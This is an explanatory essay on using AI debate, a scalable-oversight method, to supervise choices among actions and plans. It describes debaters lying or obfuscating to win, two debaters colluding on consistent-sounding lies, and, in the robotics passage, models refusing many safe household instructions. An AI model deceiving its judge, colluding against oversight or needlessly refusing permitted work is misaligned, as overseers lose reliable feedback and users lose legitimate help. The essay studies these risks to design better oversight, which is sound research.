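# Using AI debate to choose among actions, plans and policies

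## How AI debate works and what changes when the question is what to do

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a judge, who may know far less than either of them, reads the argument and picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is a form of scalable oversight, which aims to give accurate feedback to AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Researchers have analysed and tested debate mainly on questions with a correct answer, such as what happens in a story or whether a calculation is right. But people also ask AI systems what to do, and for those questions a correct answer may be hard to define or may not exist.

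The proposal grew out of ranking tasks by how hard they are for people to supervise. A person can demonstrate the easiest tasks, such as picking up a block, and a machine can learn them by imitation. A person cannot perform some harder tasks but can recognise when they are done well. For tasks that are harder still, the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be flawed, and so might the reply to that criticism. In a debate, two systems take turns criticising and replying in front of a judge until the dispute is simple enough for the judge to decide.

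### The debate game

In its simplest form the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, and each debater maximises its own probability of winning.

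The judge also needs a rule for choosing the winner. Irving and colleagues suggested one in ordinary language: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

The method rests on the central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a debater that lies gives its opponent an easy way to win. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. Based on it, they hoped that both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium, meaning any pair of strategies where neither debater gains by changing only its own. They also hoped that ordinary training methods can get close to such an equilibrium, and that the resulting systems are about as capable as systems trained without safety measures.

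They planned to train the debaters by self-play. A model debates a copy of itself many times and shifts towards the moves that won, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the board game Go. This process does not reward honesty as such. Irving and Askell (2019) write in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that the debaters "are not motivated by truth separate from the human's judgments". A single debate between untrained systems therefore proves little. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that someone who ran the game only once would have no particular reason to believe the answer, and that the purpose of the game is to supply the right training signal. After training, users can stop at the second step and take the opening answer, because a well-trained debater opens with the answer it could defend.

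A judge can learn from a short debate because strong debaters leave out the weaker replies. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points, replies and replies to replies. Two strong debaters follow only one path through it, each choosing the reply that most damages the other side. The judge is in a similar position to an amateur who watches two Go professionals play one game and learns something about which of them is stronger without being able to assess the individual moves. The comparison holds only if both debaters are strong enough to find the damaging replies.

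To find out whether the opponent adds anything, experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The judge questions a single expert who argues for one of two answers, which is the right one in half of the cases. They designed it as a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common practice of training a model on people's ratings of its outputs. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this training teaches the model to sound truthful. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it would have given anyway and the other argues against it. This is closer to how advisers behave, since they normally recommend what they favour.

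### What optimal debate can decide

The strongest theoretical argument for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies yes-or-no problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, so that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. Working alone, such an algorithm can answer the questions in the class P. If an AI system proposes a solution x and H only checks it, the reachable class is NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Now let a second debater reply with y. The first debater, Alice, wins if

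∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that she can make some statement x to which no reply y from her opponent, Bob, turns the judge against her. Each further statement adds another "there exists" or "for all" to the front of the formula. When the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the reachable class is PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play gives the right answer.

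Irving and colleagues illustrated this with the example of counting prime numbers. As a small case, suppose the question is how many primes lie below 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. She must then split her count between the two halves of the range. She claims four primes below 8, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, which is false. Bob challenges the second claim, so Alice splits the three into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the two, and Alice claims that one of 12 and 13 is prime and one of 14 and 15 is. Bob challenges the last pair, and Alice has to name the prime. She names 15. The judge sees that 15 is 3 times 5, and Alice loses.

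The judge has checked only a few sums and one number. There are 2ⁿ numbers of up to n binary digits, too many to check one by one when n is large, but the debate takes only about n rounds. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no winning reply. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge doesn't need to read the whole transcript. For any problem that debate can decide efficiently, the judge can inspect a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, because one debater can write out the entire computation and the other can point to the wrong step.

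These results depend on assumptions that matter a good deal once the question is practical. The judge in the theorem is, in the words of Irving and colleagues, "limited but free of error". People make mistakes, and so do the AI models that stand in for them. In one comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, but appeared to lower that of another, Claude Sonnet 4. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows how much harm a few wrong verdicts can do. It constructs learning problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes if every verdict is correct, but on which k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the label after each guess, a good learner's error rate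 settles to the error rate of the labels, but in debate it may never do so.

The theorem also assumes optimal play. Lechner and colleagues stress that training may not find a winning strategy even when one exists, and they give examples where two opposed debaters cannot learn the right answers while two cooperating ones learn them after a constant number of mistakes. Real debaters also lack the unlimited computing power that the theorem assumes. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes how this became a serious obstacle. A dishonest debater can produce a long argument with an error somewhere inside it, and an opponent who is sure that the conclusion is false may still have no computationally feasible way to find the error. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

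The protocol that Li and colleagues propose in response penalises fragile arguments. Suppose a claim is true if most papers in a field support it. If Alice says that two thirds of them do, and the claim is false, then at least a quarter of the papers she relies on do not support it, and Bob can expose her by checking a handful at random. If she says that 50 out of 99 do, a single bad paper would overturn her case, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The rules therefore let him win by showing that her case depends on a single paper. Under these rules, honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other one does. The guarantee covers only problems that can be broken down into sub-claims so that a few errors would not change the answer. The questions are still yes-or-no, and human judgement is treated as an oracle, a source that the parties can query and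 whose answers define what is right.

Irving and colleagues started with problems that have an answer and chose a judge to suit them. But one debater has a winning strategy under any fixed judge, even one with senseless standards, because in a finite game without draws, chance or hidden moves, one player can always force a win. A debate about what to do will therefore produce a winner whether or not the question has a correct answer.

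### From what is true to what to do

The proposal for AI debate included choices of action from the beginning. In the abstract of the 2018 paper, the debate starts from "a question or proposed action", and OpenAI's announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), described an AI system pointing out flaws "in any proposed action". Heckett and Conitzer later studied the same use in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025), where a decision-maker hears two better-informed agents, each arguing for a different course of action.

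Values enter the debate through the word "useful" in the judge's instruction. Asked about that word in the Future of Life Institute interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving imagined someone asking the debaters "What should we do?" He said that useful then means whatever identifies the right action, and that a good debate would have to cover ethics, metaethics and strategy. Formal work tends to skip this step. Lechner and colleagues describe the hidden answer as a function f, where f(x) is the desired action when the world is in state x, and assume that this function encodes "our true preferences". If f exists, choosing an action is the same kind of problem as counting primes, only harder, but whether it exists is a separate question.

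One of the first sample questions in the 2018 paper is "Should we interview Eve?" The employer asking it has Eve's résumé and links to her past work. To answer it, the employer needs to identify the options, predict what would follow from each, decide how to value those outcomes, and commit to an action.

If only one interview slot is left, the alternatives to Eve are the other applicants, even though the question looks like a yes or no. Facts determine which options are open, such as whether the slot exists or Eve has already taken another job, but not which of the open options deserve consideration. A list of options can contain only true statements and still leave out the best one. Debate offers some protection because a debater who sees a better option can name it, as in the vacation example in the 2018 paper.

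The forecast is the most factual part, since Eve would either do the job well or not. But the employer finds out only after deciding, and only about the option it chose, so a firm that turns Eve away never learns how she would have done. If the forecast is a probability, a single outcome cannot refute it unless the forecast was 0 or 1. PSPACE includes simulating a physical process over an enormous number of steps, which sounds like forecasting, but the debate that Irving and colleagues describe for it breaks down when the process involves chance.

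Decision theorists separate valuing outcomes from judging how likely they are. The entry *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* explains that probabilities represent a person's beliefs and utilities connect the theory with the person's desires. It gives the example of a bet with an even chance of winning 100 or losing 80. The expected value is ½ × 100 − ½ × 80 = 10, so taking the bet beats declining it. If the coin is biased, the ½ is wrong and evidence can correct it. But someone who could not pay the rent after losing 80 might refuse the bet without being wrong about anything, because the loss matters more to that person than the calculation suggests.

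The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the standard theory as a minimal account of rationality, which covers whether attitudes cohere but not what it is appropriate to desire. A debater could thus give an employer reason to reconsider by showing that she prefers Eve to Frank, Frank to Grace and Grace to Eve. But many different sets of preferences are consistent, and the theory gives no grounds for criticizing any of them. In practice, forecasts are also hard to separate from values. Irving and Askell point out that values are entangled with a large number of facts. Whether Eve is "qualified", for example, depends on both.

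The commitment comes last. The *Handbook of Decision Analysis*, in its *Introduction to Decision Analysis*, adopts the definition of a decision given by Ronald Howard of Stanford, "an irrevocable allocation of resources". Inviting Eve uses up the slot, which a verdict in her favour does not do. What the firm gives up by inviting her, who has the authority to send the invitation and how easily the firm could withdraw it are questions of fact. But sending the invitation is an act, so it cannot be true or false. Two people who agree that Eve is the best candidate on present evidence may still disagree about whether to invite her today or wait for her references.

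### Three cases

What a debate about what to do can achieve depends on what, if anything, makes one answer correct. Three cases can be drawn from Irving and Askell's discussion of human values.

Some questions have a true answer that is hard to find, such as whether Eve wrote the code in her portfolio and whether that code works. The employer may lack the expertise or time to find out, but the answer does not depend on the employer's opinion. For these questions, "lie" has its ordinary meaning, and the central claim of debate means what Irving and colleagues intended.

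In other disputes the answer depends on what the judge would want after reflection. Irving and Askell imagine a person who has been shown her own biases, has access to all the world's knowledge and can think for as long as she likes. They define the aligned answer as the one she would then give, and borrow the term "reflective equilibrium" from philosophy to describe it. For example, an employer who favours graduates of famous universities might drop the preference once she noticed how it affected her shortlist. If there is an answer she would reach on reflection, a debater can be right or wrong about it, but nobody can check it directly because the reflection is imaginary. Irving and Askell say it is unclear whether the concept is well defined for actual humans, whose moral judgements come from a messy combination of processes in which reasoning plays a limited part.

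There are also choices with no correct answer. Irving and Askell expect that even at reflective equilibrium, people and cultures will still disagree about which actions are good. Two partners in a firm may know everything about Eve, think it over for years and still want different colleagues. One person choosing alone can face the same difficulty if she cannot rank the merits of two candidates. In these cases a debater can still lie about Eve's record, but saying that Eve is the right choice is not a lie, because there is no fact for the statement to contradict.

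A moral realist, who holds that some actions are right whatever anyone thinks, would object that many of these disputes have true answers that are hard to find. Irving and Askell leave that question open, noting only that goodness in this objective sense "is not yet available as a target for AI training". The question makes little practical difference to a debate, because a judge cannot use a moral fact that they have no way to check.

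Most real decisions mix the three, but the evidence about debate is concentrated on truths that are hard to establish. This is partly because, as Irving and Askell observe, an experimenter with no independent source of truth cannot measure whether a debate reached the correct answer. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* describes work at OpenAI in 2019, in which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues looked for physics problems with "clearly one right answer". While preparing the dishonest side for several promising problems, the team noticed that the question was underspecified and that there was a reasonable case for another answer. Few practical choices would meet the requirement of having one clearly right answer.

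In 2018, Irving and colleagues listed human experiments on value judgement as future work, asking whether debate would produce aligned behaviour on moral questions "where the judge is biased". Even for moral questions, this wording implies that an unbiased answer exists. Carro and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, point out that in most later experiments lying meant defending the answer marked as wrong. They used subjective questions, for which neither the judge nor the debaters have a ground truth. They also measured each model's beliefs before the debate, so that they could compare debaters arguing for their own view with debaters arguing against it.

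## Ways to put a choice among actions to debate

An employer deciding whether to interview Eve could have one AI system argue for her and another argue for Frank, or have one recommend Eve while the other looks for reasons to turn her down. A win for Eve in the first debate shows that the judge preferred her to one rival, while a win in the second shows only that she is good enough to interview.

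### Rival options

Irving and colleagues explained debate using a choice among vacation destinations. Alice proposes Alaska. A traveller who hears only this answer cannot tell whether a better destination exists. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so he is ahead. Alice takes the lead by replying that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and Bali wins unless Alice has a reply to that.

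The judge may change sides after every move, so the judge's confidence is a poor guide to when the debate should stop. The traveller may feel sure of Bali after Bob's opening, having forgotten about the passport, and then feel sure of Alaska one move later, never having heard of the expedited service. The debate therefore continues until one debater doubts that any further statement would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The choice depends on the traveller's preference for warmth as well as on facts such as the speed of the passport service, so a keen skier might have stayed with Alaska from the start.

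If the traveller already knew enough to rank any two destinations, the two opening moves would be enough. Let x be Alice's destination and y Bob's, and let Alice win if the judge ranks x at least as high as y. She has a winning opening if

∃x ∀y: x ≽ y,

which means that some destination x is at least as good as every rival y. If Alice names anything worse than the best, Bob can name something better and beat her. With perfect play she therefore opens with the best destination, or with one that ties for best.

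The traveller makes a single comparison, however long the list is. Irving and colleagues contrast this with amplification, a related method in which a person breaks a question into smaller ones for an AI system to answer. The number of levels amplification needs grows with the logarithm of the number of destinations, so a knockout tournament among 1,024 destinations has ten rounds. Debate avoids these rounds because Bob searches the list and brings the judge only the strongest rival.

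The argument fails if the judge's rankings are circular, because Bob can then beat every opening. It also depends on Bob's skill, because a verdict shows only that one option beat one other. If Alice proposes a poor destination and Bob proposes a worse one, Alice's wins. As in any debate, only training makes Alice's opening worth trusting.

Now suppose that Alice responds to Bali by dropping Alaska and proposing Hawaii. Hawaii is warm, and an American traveller can go there without a passport, so it may be the best of the three. Irving and colleagues say that Bob should win anyway, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. This rule makes sense for training, though it would be strange between people, since changing one's mind is part of a good discussion. If Alice could switch without penalty, she could open with anything, wait for Bob's proposal and then improve on it. Making her lose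 for switching teaches her to open with Hawaii. The rule also keeps debates short, because each new destination would start another comparison.

In an early experiment by Irving and colleagues, an honest debater won more often when its opponent had to commit to an answer in advance. Two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that could see nothing else of the image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. With six pixels revealed, the honest program won 88.9% of games when its opponent had to name a digit before the game, but only 74.4% when the opponent could adapt its lie during the game.

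The rule has a drawback for a person who wants advice from one debate. The traveller hears about Hawaii, but the verdict still goes to Bali. The obvious remedy is to hold a second debate that opens with Hawaii.

A debater can also argue that the question has no confident answer, which may be the most accurate thing to say when the choice has no correct answer. Alice might say that Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to compare. Bob could defeat this by naming an advantage of Bali, if Alice cannot then name an advantage of Alaska that the judge finds incomparable to it. Irving and colleagues would have the judge reward a claim like Alice's only if the debater argues for it successfully, since otherwise a debater could win every debate by pleading ignorance.

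The options can be whole plans. BlueDot's *Can we make AI systems safer by having them debate each other?* describes a business owner who asks two models for competing growth strategies, has them debate the merits and drawbacks of each, and picks the plan of the model that makes the more compelling case. But the model with the worse plan may make the more compelling case. Comparing two growth strategies is also much harder for the judge than comparing two beaches, because the strategies can differ in many ways.

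### One plan and a critic

A judge who cannot rank two long plans may still be able to consider one plan and one objection to it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a format like this, which they call proposer-critic debate. One model writes a solution and argues for it. A second model says whether it agrees with the solution and why. The judge then labels the solution correct or incorrect. The experiments used programming problems and logic puzzles because a computer can check the answers. *When does debate help a weak judge?* lists research proposals, experimental plans and long tasks for AI agents as the longer-term targets.

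A critic helped the judge in three of the five pairings of models, where the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. A single critique brought most of the benefit, and removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference. If the same held for plans, an approve-or-reject debate could be very short.

Moving from "correct" to "approved" changes what the verdict establishes. Let A(x, c) be 1 if the judge still finds plan x acceptable after hearing objection c. Alice has a winning plan if

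∃x ∀c: A(x, c) = 1.

This formula resembles the one for vacations, but x only has to withstand every objection, rather than beat every other option. Suppose the traveller wants somewhere warm, for under $2,000, within the next three weeks. Hawaii, Bali and forty other places may qualify. Alice can win with any of them, whatever her reason for choosing it. Bob cannot object that another place would be nicer, because the traveller's standard doesn't require the nicest place. The rules could allow him to propose a better plan, but then the judge would have to rank two plans again.

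Another difficulty is that every plan has flaws. One wrong step invalidates a proof and one failed test is enough to reject a program, but any trip costs money and might go badly. If every true objection were enough to reject a plan, Bob would always win and the judge would approve nothing. The judge needs a threshold, and where to set it depends on what happens after a rejection. A mediocre trip may deserve approval if the alternative is staying at home, but not if Alice can propose another one. So even a judge who is shown only one plan is comparing it with an alternative, and the rules should specify that alternative.

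Robotics research gives an idea of how serious a problem needless rejections can be. *MADRA* (Wang, Zhao and Zhang, 2025) describes a system that decides whether a household robot should accept an instruction. Several language models judge whether the instruction is safe and give reasons. A separate model scores the reasons for logic, evidence, clarity and attention to hazards, and the first models then revise their judgments. They decide by unanimous agreement or, if that fails, by majority vote. This is a looser kind of debate, since no model wins or loses.

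Some of the test instructions were harmless but closely resembled dangerous ones, such as putting a ceramic bowl, rather than a metal one, in the microwave. With a single model prompted to reason about safety, the robot rejected 85% of the unsafe instructions, but it also rejected up to 40% of the safe ones and completed only 32%. With the group discussion, it rejected 92% of the unsafe instructions and completed 73% of the safe ones. However, the models discuss the instruction before the robot has a plan, so they can miss dangers that the plan introduces.

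*An AI alignment research agenda based on asymmetric debate* argues that a proposer and a critic are closer to the original theory of debate than two rivals are. In the prime-counting example, only Alice gives an answer, and Bob's job is to find the error in it. In a hypothetical drug-discovery example, the proposer announces a new drug and supplies measurements from an automated laboratory. The critic, which has access to all the laboratory's sensors, looks for a mistake, and the judge decides whether to accept the result. The paper proposes using the critic only in training, because in deployment it might persuade the judge to block honest actions.

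### Playing the choice out

For some choices, the debaters can play instead of arguing. AlphaZero can name the best move in a Go position, but a novice can't assess it. A second copy of AlphaZero can show a countermove, and the two copies can keep playing until the game ends and the novice can count the score. Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero as their debate model with the rules of Go in place of the human judge. The result is evidence about the first move as long as both sides play well afterwards. A good move can still lead to a loss if a blunder follows it, and the novice would have trouble telling which move caused the loss.

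Suppose instead that a shop is considering a second branch. Alice proposes opening it in the spring, and Bob replies that a competitor will cut its prices. Bob's reply is only a prediction, which Alice can deny, whereas a countermove in Go changes the board. The rules of Go also determine which replies are possible, what position each one leads to, when the game ends and who wins. For the shop, the debaters would need a model of the market that both accept, a date at which to stop, and a way to value the shop's position on that date.

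A business owner could score expansion plans by profit, but may also care about the staff or about having weekends free. If no formula covers all of this, the judge has to compare the outcomes directly. That could still help, since a person who cannot rank two expansion plans may find it easy to rank two descriptions of life three years later. Unlike scoring a game of Go, though, this works only if the descriptions are accurate.

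Go also has an opponent who is trying to win, while the weather and most customers aren't trying to make the shop fail. If Bob may choose any event that could happen, he will choose the worst one, so he could defeat a plan for a picnic in the desert by choosing rain, however unlikely it is. Play is therefore better suited to choices that face a real opponent, such as a negotiating position or the defence of a computer network. For other choices, the debaters also have to argue about how likely each countermove is.

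### Plans too long to read

A plan may be too long for the judge to read. Irving and colleagues give the example of a 100-page summary of the effectiveness of quantitative easing, which is large-scale bond buying by central banks. Each debater commits to a complete answer at the start, and both can then reveal small parts of either answer. The judge sees only these parts but chooses between the complete answers.

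Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies the idea to a contract of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check whether it does what the client wants. A second AI system trained to find flaws can point to a few lines, and a person can quickly judge whether they defeat the contract's purpose. This assumes the client's purpose is clear enough to judge the lines against.

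The passages have to be genuine. Irving and colleagues observe that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the coin is never revealed. In some of the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a tool checked that each passage a debater quoted appeared in the source. A genuine passage can still mislead out of context, but the opponent can reveal the next paragraph. Hiding most of the text also offers some protection, because if Bob has written a harmful plan, Alice can warn the judge before the judge has seen much of it.

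Some flaws can't be shown by quoting a single passage. If Bob says that the contract has no termination clause, he has nothing to quote. But Alice could refute him by quoting the clause if it existed, so her failure to do so is evidence that it is missing. If two clauses conflict, Bob can quote both, even if they are 900 pages apart.

A critic could also prolong the debate by raising one objection after another. Irving and colleagues discuss a debate over a mathematical proof several thousand pages long. The critic has to say where the *first* mistake is, so it cannot drop that claim and attack a different line. The steps of a plan do not depend on one another so strictly, but the rules could make the critic begin with its most serious objection and win or lose on that objection alone.

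A harder case is a plan with a thousand small expenses, each reasonable, that add up to more than the client can pay. Alice can state the total, and the debaters can keep dividing it, as they did with the primes, until they reach a single item they disagree on.

### Trade-offs with many sides

This works for the expenses because they can be added together, but the reasons for and against a plan often can't be. Irving and colleagues raise this as an objection to their own method. Many judgements require a person to combine several lines of evidence, but a debate follows only one. The vacation debate ended with the passport service, without covering the price of the flights or the quality of the beaches.

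They reply that one debater can summarize all the evidence and the other can challenge any part of the summary. The debate then narrows to the disputed part. They say this works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but may not give the right result in general.

Debating a sum of scores can lead to the wrong choice because small exaggerations add up. Suppose the traveller gives Alaska 24 points, and Alice claims 30 for Bali: 9 for weather, 8 for beaches, 7 for cost and 6 for the journey. She has exaggerated each figure by 2, so Bali's correct total is 22 and Alaska is the better choice. Bob challenges the beaches score and proves that it should be 6, which lowers Bali's total only to 28. If the judge asks only whether Bob's challenge reverses the ranking, Alice wins with the worse destination. If any exaggeration loses, Bob wins, but an honest debater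 who made one trivial slip would lose too. That strict rule suits the count of primes, which has one exact value, but it is much less clear that anyone could prove a beach is worth 6 points and not 8.

Other considerations can't be added together. A trip to Bali is worth nothing without a passport, however good the beaches are. Alice's summary would have to include a rule for combining the considerations, and Bob could challenge that rule. They would then be arguing about what the traveller wants, and there may be no smaller fact for the judge to check.

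Weak evidence causes a related problem. Alice may have six modest reasons for Bali that are convincing only together, but under the usual rules Bob needs to refute only one of them to win. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated their confidence in it. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and that only experiments can show whether such debates work.

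### Assigned and chosen sides

Each of these formats also needs a rule for who argues for which action. In most experiments the researchers assign the sides, so an advocate may have to defend a plan it rates worse than its opponent's. The judge therefore can't treat an advocate's support for a plan as evidence that the plan is good, and must rely on the arguments alone.

Assigned sides can still be useful in training. A developer could have a model write two plans, assign one debater to each, and train the model to prefer the plan that wins. Neither debater has an incentive to say which plan is better. The developer hopes each will expose the other plan's faults so that the judge can tell which is better. But training also rewards a debater whenever it wins with the worse plan.

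Irving and colleagues intended both debaters to choose what to argue for, even if they chose the same thing, so that neither would have the job of fooling the judge. In open debate, only one debater picks its answer, and the other has to argue for the opposite one. Kenton and colleagues found that judges caught the first debater's wrong choices more often than a consultant's, and suggested that later experiments let both debaters choose freely.

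"The opposite answer" is easy to define when there are two options, but when there are more, the opposite of Alaska could be Bali, Hawaii or staying at home. Kenton and colleagues made two-option questions from multiple-choice tests by pairing the correct answer with a random wrong one. However, a rival picked at random from a long list will usually be weak and will make Alaska look better than it is. If Bob picks the rival himself, he has a reason to find the strongest one, as the two-move argument requires.

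When both debaters are free to choose, they may recommend the same option, such as Hawaii, leaving the judge with nothing to compare. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* favours letting them agree, but warns that the evidence becomes uninformative if a debater commits to its opponent's answer at the outset. It proposes that this debater commit only after all the evidence has been presented, so that it can criticise freely but must still commit to an answer. Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree with the proposer and allowed both to win, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

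*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the contest with a process borrowed from mediation. The models work together to find the source of their disagreement and resolve it, and the judge then checks their consensus. Under these rules, Alice could bring up Hawaii at any point without losing. But Irving and colleagues had considered rewarding both debaters for honesty and decided against it, arguing that without an independent definition of honesty, the two could collude on lies that sound consistent. When a choice depends on the judge's values, agreement may be even weaker evidence that the choice is good, because two copies of a model can share a preference that the judge does not.

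### Separating planners, critics and choosers

In the vacation debate, Alice proposes a destination, defends it and attacks the alternative. In *The Open Agency Model*, Eric Drexler argues for giving such roles to separate systems. When people ask for plans, a range of AI models produces them, and most are discarded. Other models compare and criticise the plans to help people select one. Still others carry it out in bounded tasks with budgets and schedules, while people monitor the results and revise the plan. Drexler contrasts this with a single agent that plans and acts towards its own goals and whose plans may stay hidden. In his travel example, AI systems propose alternatives, advise on the choice and carry out only the reservations.

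Debaters could serve as the critics in this arrangement. They would not have written the plans, so they would have no proposal of their own to protect. But Drexler is describing roles, and he says very capable models could fill any or all of them. If one model fills them all, its critics may overlook the same things as its planners, which is one reason for the diverse and independent evaluation he calls for.

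A commenter on *The open agency model* objected that a system can drift towards bad results even if all its parts behave well, as a corporation of good people can. The commenter also objected that the goals of large organisations are often very hard to change. A choice of plans could go wrong in a similar way. If no planner proposes Hawaii and no critic asks about it, the traveller will choose between Alaska and Bali, however well the debate goes.

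## Debating consequences that nobody can be sure of

Suppose the shop owner is choosing between two plans. Plan A is to open the second branch, which would gain $10,000 if it succeeds and lose $50,000 if it fails. Plan B is to keep the existing shop open later, which would gain $3,000 for certain. If the branch has a 10% chance of failing, plan A is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, in thousands of dollars, so it beats plan B. For any chance of failure p, plan A is worth

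10(1 − p) − 50p = 10 − 60p,

which drops to 3 when p is 7/60, or about 11.7%. If Alice argues for the branch and puts the chance of failure at 10%, Bob can reverse the decision by persuading the owner that it is 12%. The choice depends on less than two percentage points.

The owner is opening one branch, and its outcome would not show whether Alice or Bob was right, because a failure is only 1.2 times as likely on Bob's figure of 12% as on Alice's figure of 10%. To tell the two figures apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction, she would need to open about 2,600 branches under the same conditions.

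### Simulations that include chance

A debater can argue for a forecast by simulating what would happen. For long simulations, Irving and colleagues proposed the same halving method as for counting primes. The debaters keep halving the simulated period until their disagreement narrows to a single step, which the judge checks. This works only if each step has one correct result.

When results depend on chance, a step can turn out in several ways, and Alice can choose which one to present. Suppose each day at the new branch is equally likely to be good or bad, and Alice presents a simulated month of 30 good days. Bob cannot object to any particular day, because a good day is plausible. But the chance of 30 in a row is 1 in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion. The protocol therefore fails if the owner wants to know what a typical month would be like.

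Fixing the randomness in advance would make the PSPACE theorem apply again, but Irving and colleagues expected that real AI systems could not learn to play this version of debate, especially where small changes have large effects. A computer generates random-looking numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. If the question specifies the seed, each step has one correct result. A system that has learned a lot about shops might know that one branch in ten fails, but it would have to run every step to find out whether the branch fails under seed 48,213. The result would describe only one simulated future, and the owner needs to know how many end badly.

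Irving and colleagues considered two other replies Bob could make. He could point to a quantity that develops implausibly, such as the running count of good days, but they doubted that such a quantity always exists. Or he could present a second simulation in which every step is just as plausible and the branch fails. This would show that single simulations cannot settle the question, but he could use the same reply against a typical month. They left the problem open.

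### Stating the odds before the draw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, solved part of the problem by no longer letting Alice choose the random results. "Doubly-efficient" means that the judge checks very little and that an honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation, even if its opponent has an unlimited amount.

Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions include leaving out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Competent people may disagree about whether a flaw is clear, so the paper models human judgement as a stochastic oracle. Each time someone asks it the same question it may give a different answer, but the probability of a "yes" stays fixed. The same kind of oracle can represent observations of the world. At each step of the task:

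1. Alice states the probability that the oracle would answer "yes". For one study, she might say that there is a 75% chance that a rater would find a clear flaw.
2. Two isolated copies of the debaters, one of each, name random numbers between 0 and 1. The debaters add the numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.62 and 0.71 give 0.33.
3. If the result is no greater than Alice's probability, the step counts as a "yes". Since 0.33 is below 0.75, this run of the review treats the study as flawed and leaves it out.
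4. Bob either lets the debate continue or stops it and challenges Alice's probability.
5. If he challenges it, the judge puts that one question to the oracle many times. Bob wins if the share of "yes" answers differs from Alice's figure by more than a small tolerance. Otherwise Alice wins.

If Bob never challenges, the result of the last step decides the debate. The sum in the second step is random if either number is random, so neither debater can control the run alone. To get 30 good days, Alice would have to state that a good day is almost certain, and Bob could challenge her on the first day.

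The same method applies when Alice proposes a plan and then argues, step by step, that it would have the desired outcome. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider such problems arguably the most important for safety. The debate establishes that people would accept Alice's argument if they examined all of it with great care, but the plan could still fail.

The guarantee also assumes a clear answer. If the full procedure would return "yes" more than two thirds of the time, an honest Alice wins at least 60% of debates. If it would return "yes" less than one third of the time, she wins at most 40%, however she plays. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result reduces the error. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, a 2023 DeepMind project, proves the theorem in a form that the proof checker Lean has verified.

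### What one challenge costs

The judge's check has to be very precise, because small exaggerations can add up. Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds 99.9% of the time. The plan then succeeds about 37% of the time. If Alice exaggerates each step's chance of success by just a twentieth of a percentage point, to 99.95%, the plan's chance of success appears to be about 61%.

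To control this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the procedure to satisfy a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the final answer can change. Let O(z) be the true probability of a "yes" to question z, and let O′(z) be any other set of probabilities. The procedure is K-Lipschitz if

|P(final "yes" under O) − P(final "yes" under O′)| < K × (largest difference between O(z) and O′(z)).

If the result depends on a single judgement, K is about 1. For the 1,000-step plan, changing each probability by 0.05 points moved the result by 24 points, so K is at least about 470.

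The cost of a challenge follows from the constants in the paper. The judge sets d = 150K, rounded up, allows a tolerance of 1/(4d), and asks the disputed question 192 × d² × ln 100 times. In the easy case where K is 1, d is 150 and the tolerance is 1/600, or a sixth of a percentage point. The number of repetitions is

192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

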